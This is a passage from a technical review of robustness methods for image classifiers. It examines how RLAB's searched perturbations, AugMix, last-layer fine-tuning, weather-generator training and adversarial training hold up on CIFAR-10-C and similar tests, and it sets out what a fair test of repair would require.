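new picture = m × x + (1 − m) × (w₁ × chain₁(x) + w₂ × chain₂(x) + w₃ × chain₃(x))

The weights w are random and add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. Training also penalizes differences between the network's predictions for the original and two such blends. Hendrycks and colleagues left out noise, blur, contrast and brightness because these are among the test distortions.

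RLAB's filters include noise, blur and brightness. In their paper on searched test sets, Sarkar and colleagues write that CIFAR-10-C "contains the same corruptions that we apply in our framework". The retraining images probably had Gaussian noise, the filter used for most of the RLAB experiments. Gaussian noise is one of CIFAR-10-C's 15 distortions, and two others, shot and impulse noise, are similar to it.

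This overlap could account for much of RLAB's lead. Suppose a network loses 45 points of accuracy on each of four noise-like distortions and 13 points on each of the other 11, an average loss of 21.5 points. If training in noise cuts each of the first four losses to 8 points, the average falls to 11.7 without any improvement on the other 11. Separate results for each distortion would show whether this happened.

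Leaving out the exact test distortions may not be enough. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that shifting and overlaying copies of a picture helps with motion blur, because the result looks blurred. They measured the similarity of two alterations by how they change the features in a network's last hidden layer, h:

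f(t) = average over pictures x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

To measure the distance from a training method to a test distortion, Mintun and colleagues sampled the method's alterations, computed f for each, and took the smallest distance to the distortion's average f. They used the smallest distance because a few training examples similar to the distortion are enough to keep error on it low. In one experiment, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures had it. Across 512 combinations of training operations, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error on 12 of CIFAR-10-C's 15 distortions.

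They then made 30 new distortions and kept the ten least like those in CIFAR-10-C, setting their strengths so that they were about as hard for an ordinary network as the CIFAR-10-C distortions. The table includes Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches at random positions. The last column leaves out the one new distortion that scatters dark pixels, much as impulse noise scatters bright ones.

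| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on the ten new distortions | Without the scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0% | 27.1% | 25.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 25.5% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 16.7% |

Patch Gaussian lowers the error on CIFAR-10-C by ten points, but its average gain on the other nine new distortions is zero. AugMix also helps less on these than on CIFAR-10-C, but it still helps a good deal. The images used to retrain with RLAB resemble those of Patch Gaussian, except that a search chose the patches. RLAB's gains could therefore have the same limits, and the CIFAR-10-C average can't rule this out.

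### Changing only the last layer

Sagar and colleagues retrained classifiers on failures from their map of rotation, darkness and saturation. A person picked a setting where the agent had found many failures, such as (4, 0, 1), and the researchers fine-tuned only the network's last layer on it, using a low learning rate of 0.001 to preserve accuracy elsewhere. Failures at that setting became less frequent, but new, lower peaks in failures appeared at other settings. The researchers suggest fine-tuning again on those peaks if they matter.

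The new peaks could appear even if the repair did no damage elsewhere. The map shows only shares, so lowering one setting's share raises the others. If a repair lowers the first of three Q-values from 2 to 0 and leaves the others at 1 and 0, the second setting's share rises from 24% to 58%, although its Q-value is unchanged. A count of how often the agent picks each setting has the same problem. Failure rates at all 125 settings, before and after the repair, would show whether it had caused more failures at other settings or just made existing ones more visible.

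For AlexNet, the agent's total reward rose after fine-tuning. Sagar and colleagues explain that AlexNet fails at so many settings that repairing one doesn't ensure a better network overall. They don't report accuracy on unaltered photographs after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning the last layer can only reweight features that the earlier layers compute. If a dark, tilted beagle and a dark, tilted basset produce the same features, no last layer can tell them apart. Retraining can change the earlier layers too and still update few weights. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) updated only 3.6% of a vision transformer's weights, chosen across its attention and feed-forward layers. The resulting network resisted four pixel attacks better than one with all its weights retrained. This result doesn't show whether the same choice of weights works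 for rotation or darkness.

### Snow and rain on traffic signs

A search during training is worth its cost only if hard examples teach the network more than random ones. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, tested this with model-based robust training. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* explains, this method can learn a model of natural variation from data when nobody can write one down. A generator G takes a clean picture x and a list of numbers z, and returns the picture with snow or rain. With L for the classifier's error and θ for its weights, training aims to

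minimise over θ the average of [largest L(f(G(x, z)), y) over the allowed z]

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues approximated the inner maximum in several ways, none of which uses reinforcement learning. The method that needs the least compute draws one random z, and another draws ten and keeps the worst. The adversarial version takes ten gradient steps towards a worse z, and a mixed version starts those steps from the worst of ten random draws.

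They trained a small network on 19,610 clear pictures of 14 kinds of traffic sign, together with an altered copy of each, and ran every method five times. Besides accuracy, they measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a network is 90% confident in a group of answers and gets 60% of them right, the gap is 30 points. These are the results at the strongest severity, with the generator also set to its strongest level:

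| Training | Accuracy in snow | Accuracy in rain | Calibration error in rain | Search per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures only | under 70% | 57.9% | over 30% | none |
| AugMix | about 55% | 29.7% | 54.6% | none |
| One random draw | 76.1% | 59.2% | 20–22% | none |
| Worst of ten draws | 76.2% | 59.5% | 20–22% | 10 draws |
| Adversarial | 75.8% | 62.8% | 20.6% | 10 gradient steps |
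| Worst of ten, then adversarial | not given | 60.1% | 20.0% | 10 draws and 10 steps |

In snow, adversarial and random training showed no clear difference in accuracy, with a 95% interval for the gap of −1.3 to 1.9 points. In rain, adversarial training was 3.6 points more accurate but took the longest of the methods timed. Adding random draws before the gradient steps took more computation and didn't help.

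The strength of the rain in the training examples mattered more than the adversarial search. Training on milder rain raised accuracy in the heaviest rain to 66.1% for random draws and 70.2% for adversarial training. This was a gain of about seven points for each method, while the search added about four. Perhaps the generator's heaviest rain hid too much of the sign for the network to learn from it.

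Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that random draws are the efficient compromise, with no significant loss in three of their four comparisons. The exception is accuracy in rain, where adversarial training led by 4.1 points (p = 0.016). That difference wouldn't pass a strict correction for four comparisons, and they chose the best version of each method by its test results. But adversarial training was ahead in rain at both training strengths, so it probably has a small advantage there.

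AugMix's poor result is weak evidence about AugMix in general, because this version lacked the penalty for inconsistent predictions. The generator had also presumably learned from snowy and rainy pictures like those in the test, so this comparison has the same overlap between training and test as RLAB's. The study reports each kind of weather separately, so it doesn't show whether networks trained on snow also improve in rain.

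### Adversarial training and misleading backgrounds

Training on pixel perturbations may do little to help a network handle other changes. In the AugMix experiments, it lowered the average error on CIFAR-10-C only from 29.0% to 27.2%. It can also do harm when a correlation in the training data, such as water birds appearing against water, doesn't hold in the test data. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training with an L2 limit makes models rely more on misleading features such as these backgrounds. With an L-infinity limit, this happened only when the misleading feature had a larger scale than the real one.

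Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when L-infinity perturbations help instead. They fitted a linear classifier to artificial data with a real and a misleading feature, perturbed the data against that classifier, and fitted a second one to the perturbed data. They then compared the two on test data where the misleading feature no longer predicted the label.

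Suppose the bird's shape has a signal of 2 and the background a signal of 1, and the first classifier weights them 3 to 1 because the background is sometimes wrong. An L-infinity perturbation of 0.5 takes the same amount from both and leaves 1.5 and 0.5, so the shape is three times as strong as the background. An L2 perturbation of the same length takes from each in proportion to its weight and leaves about 1.33 and 0.78, a ratio of only 1.7. With the L2 perturbation, the second classifier will therefore rely more on the background than the first did.

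Wang and colleagues found that L-infinity perturbations helped over a wide range of conditions when the misleading link was moderate. When the link was very strong, they helped only if the real feature was easier to learn. L2 perturbations were generally harmful. The theory covers linear classifiers, and the experiments used artificial data with two features, so neither gives direct evidence about weather or camera noise.

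Still, the L2 result suggests a risk for RLAB, which puts noise on the patches that matter most to the classifier. If those patches show a beagle's muzzle, retraining might teach the network to rely on the grass in the background instead. Testing on CIFAR-10-C wouldn't reveal this, because its images keep their original backgrounds.

### A fair test of repair

A fair test of the retrained network needs distortions, images and search methods that were not used in training, as well as a new search for failures in that network. It also needs a comparison network retrained with the same amount of noise on randomly chosen patches, to separate the benefit of the search from the benefit of training on noise.

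The test distortions should look different from those in training, not just have different names. *BIRD* (2025) trained teacher networks on ImageNet-C's usual distortions and tested their students on the four extra ones, which Mintun and colleagues warn are too similar to the usual set. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. They tested on both CIFAR-10-C and the dissimilar distortions, and their noise training left out every noise type found in either test set. They trained on generated pictures repainted in artistic styles and reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

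Testing on new pictures matters because a network can memorise its training examples, as Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network largely did. Sarkar and colleagues did test on new pictures, retraining on the training set and evaluating on the test set.

They also tried other searches on the retrained ResNet-50. The table gives its error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Retrained on pictures from | Tested with SimBA | Tested with Square Attack | Tested with RLAB |
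|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | not given | 55.83% | 88.60% |
| Square Attack | 99.80% | not given | 97.80% |
| RLAB | 7.81% | 51.61% | not given |

Retraining with RLAB protected the network well against SimBA, but Square Attack still fooled it about half the time. The table omits results for RLAB against the network retrained with RLAB, which would be the most direct test of the retraining. It is unclear whether the attacks were run again on each retrained network or reused saved images.

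Because of that difference, a repaired network might classify 95% of the old failures correctly even though a new search could still fool it on every picture by raising the average L2 distance from 2.48 to 2.60. Judged by the old pictures, the repair would look almost complete, but the distance to a failure would have grown by only 5%. Sarkar and colleagues' charts show that RLAB needed more steps and a larger L2 distance to fool the retrained networks, both on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. This is better evidence of a repair than the CIFAR-10-C scores.

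The agent should also be retrained. It learned its policy by attacking the original network, so if it finds no failures in the retrained network, that might only mean the policy is out of date.
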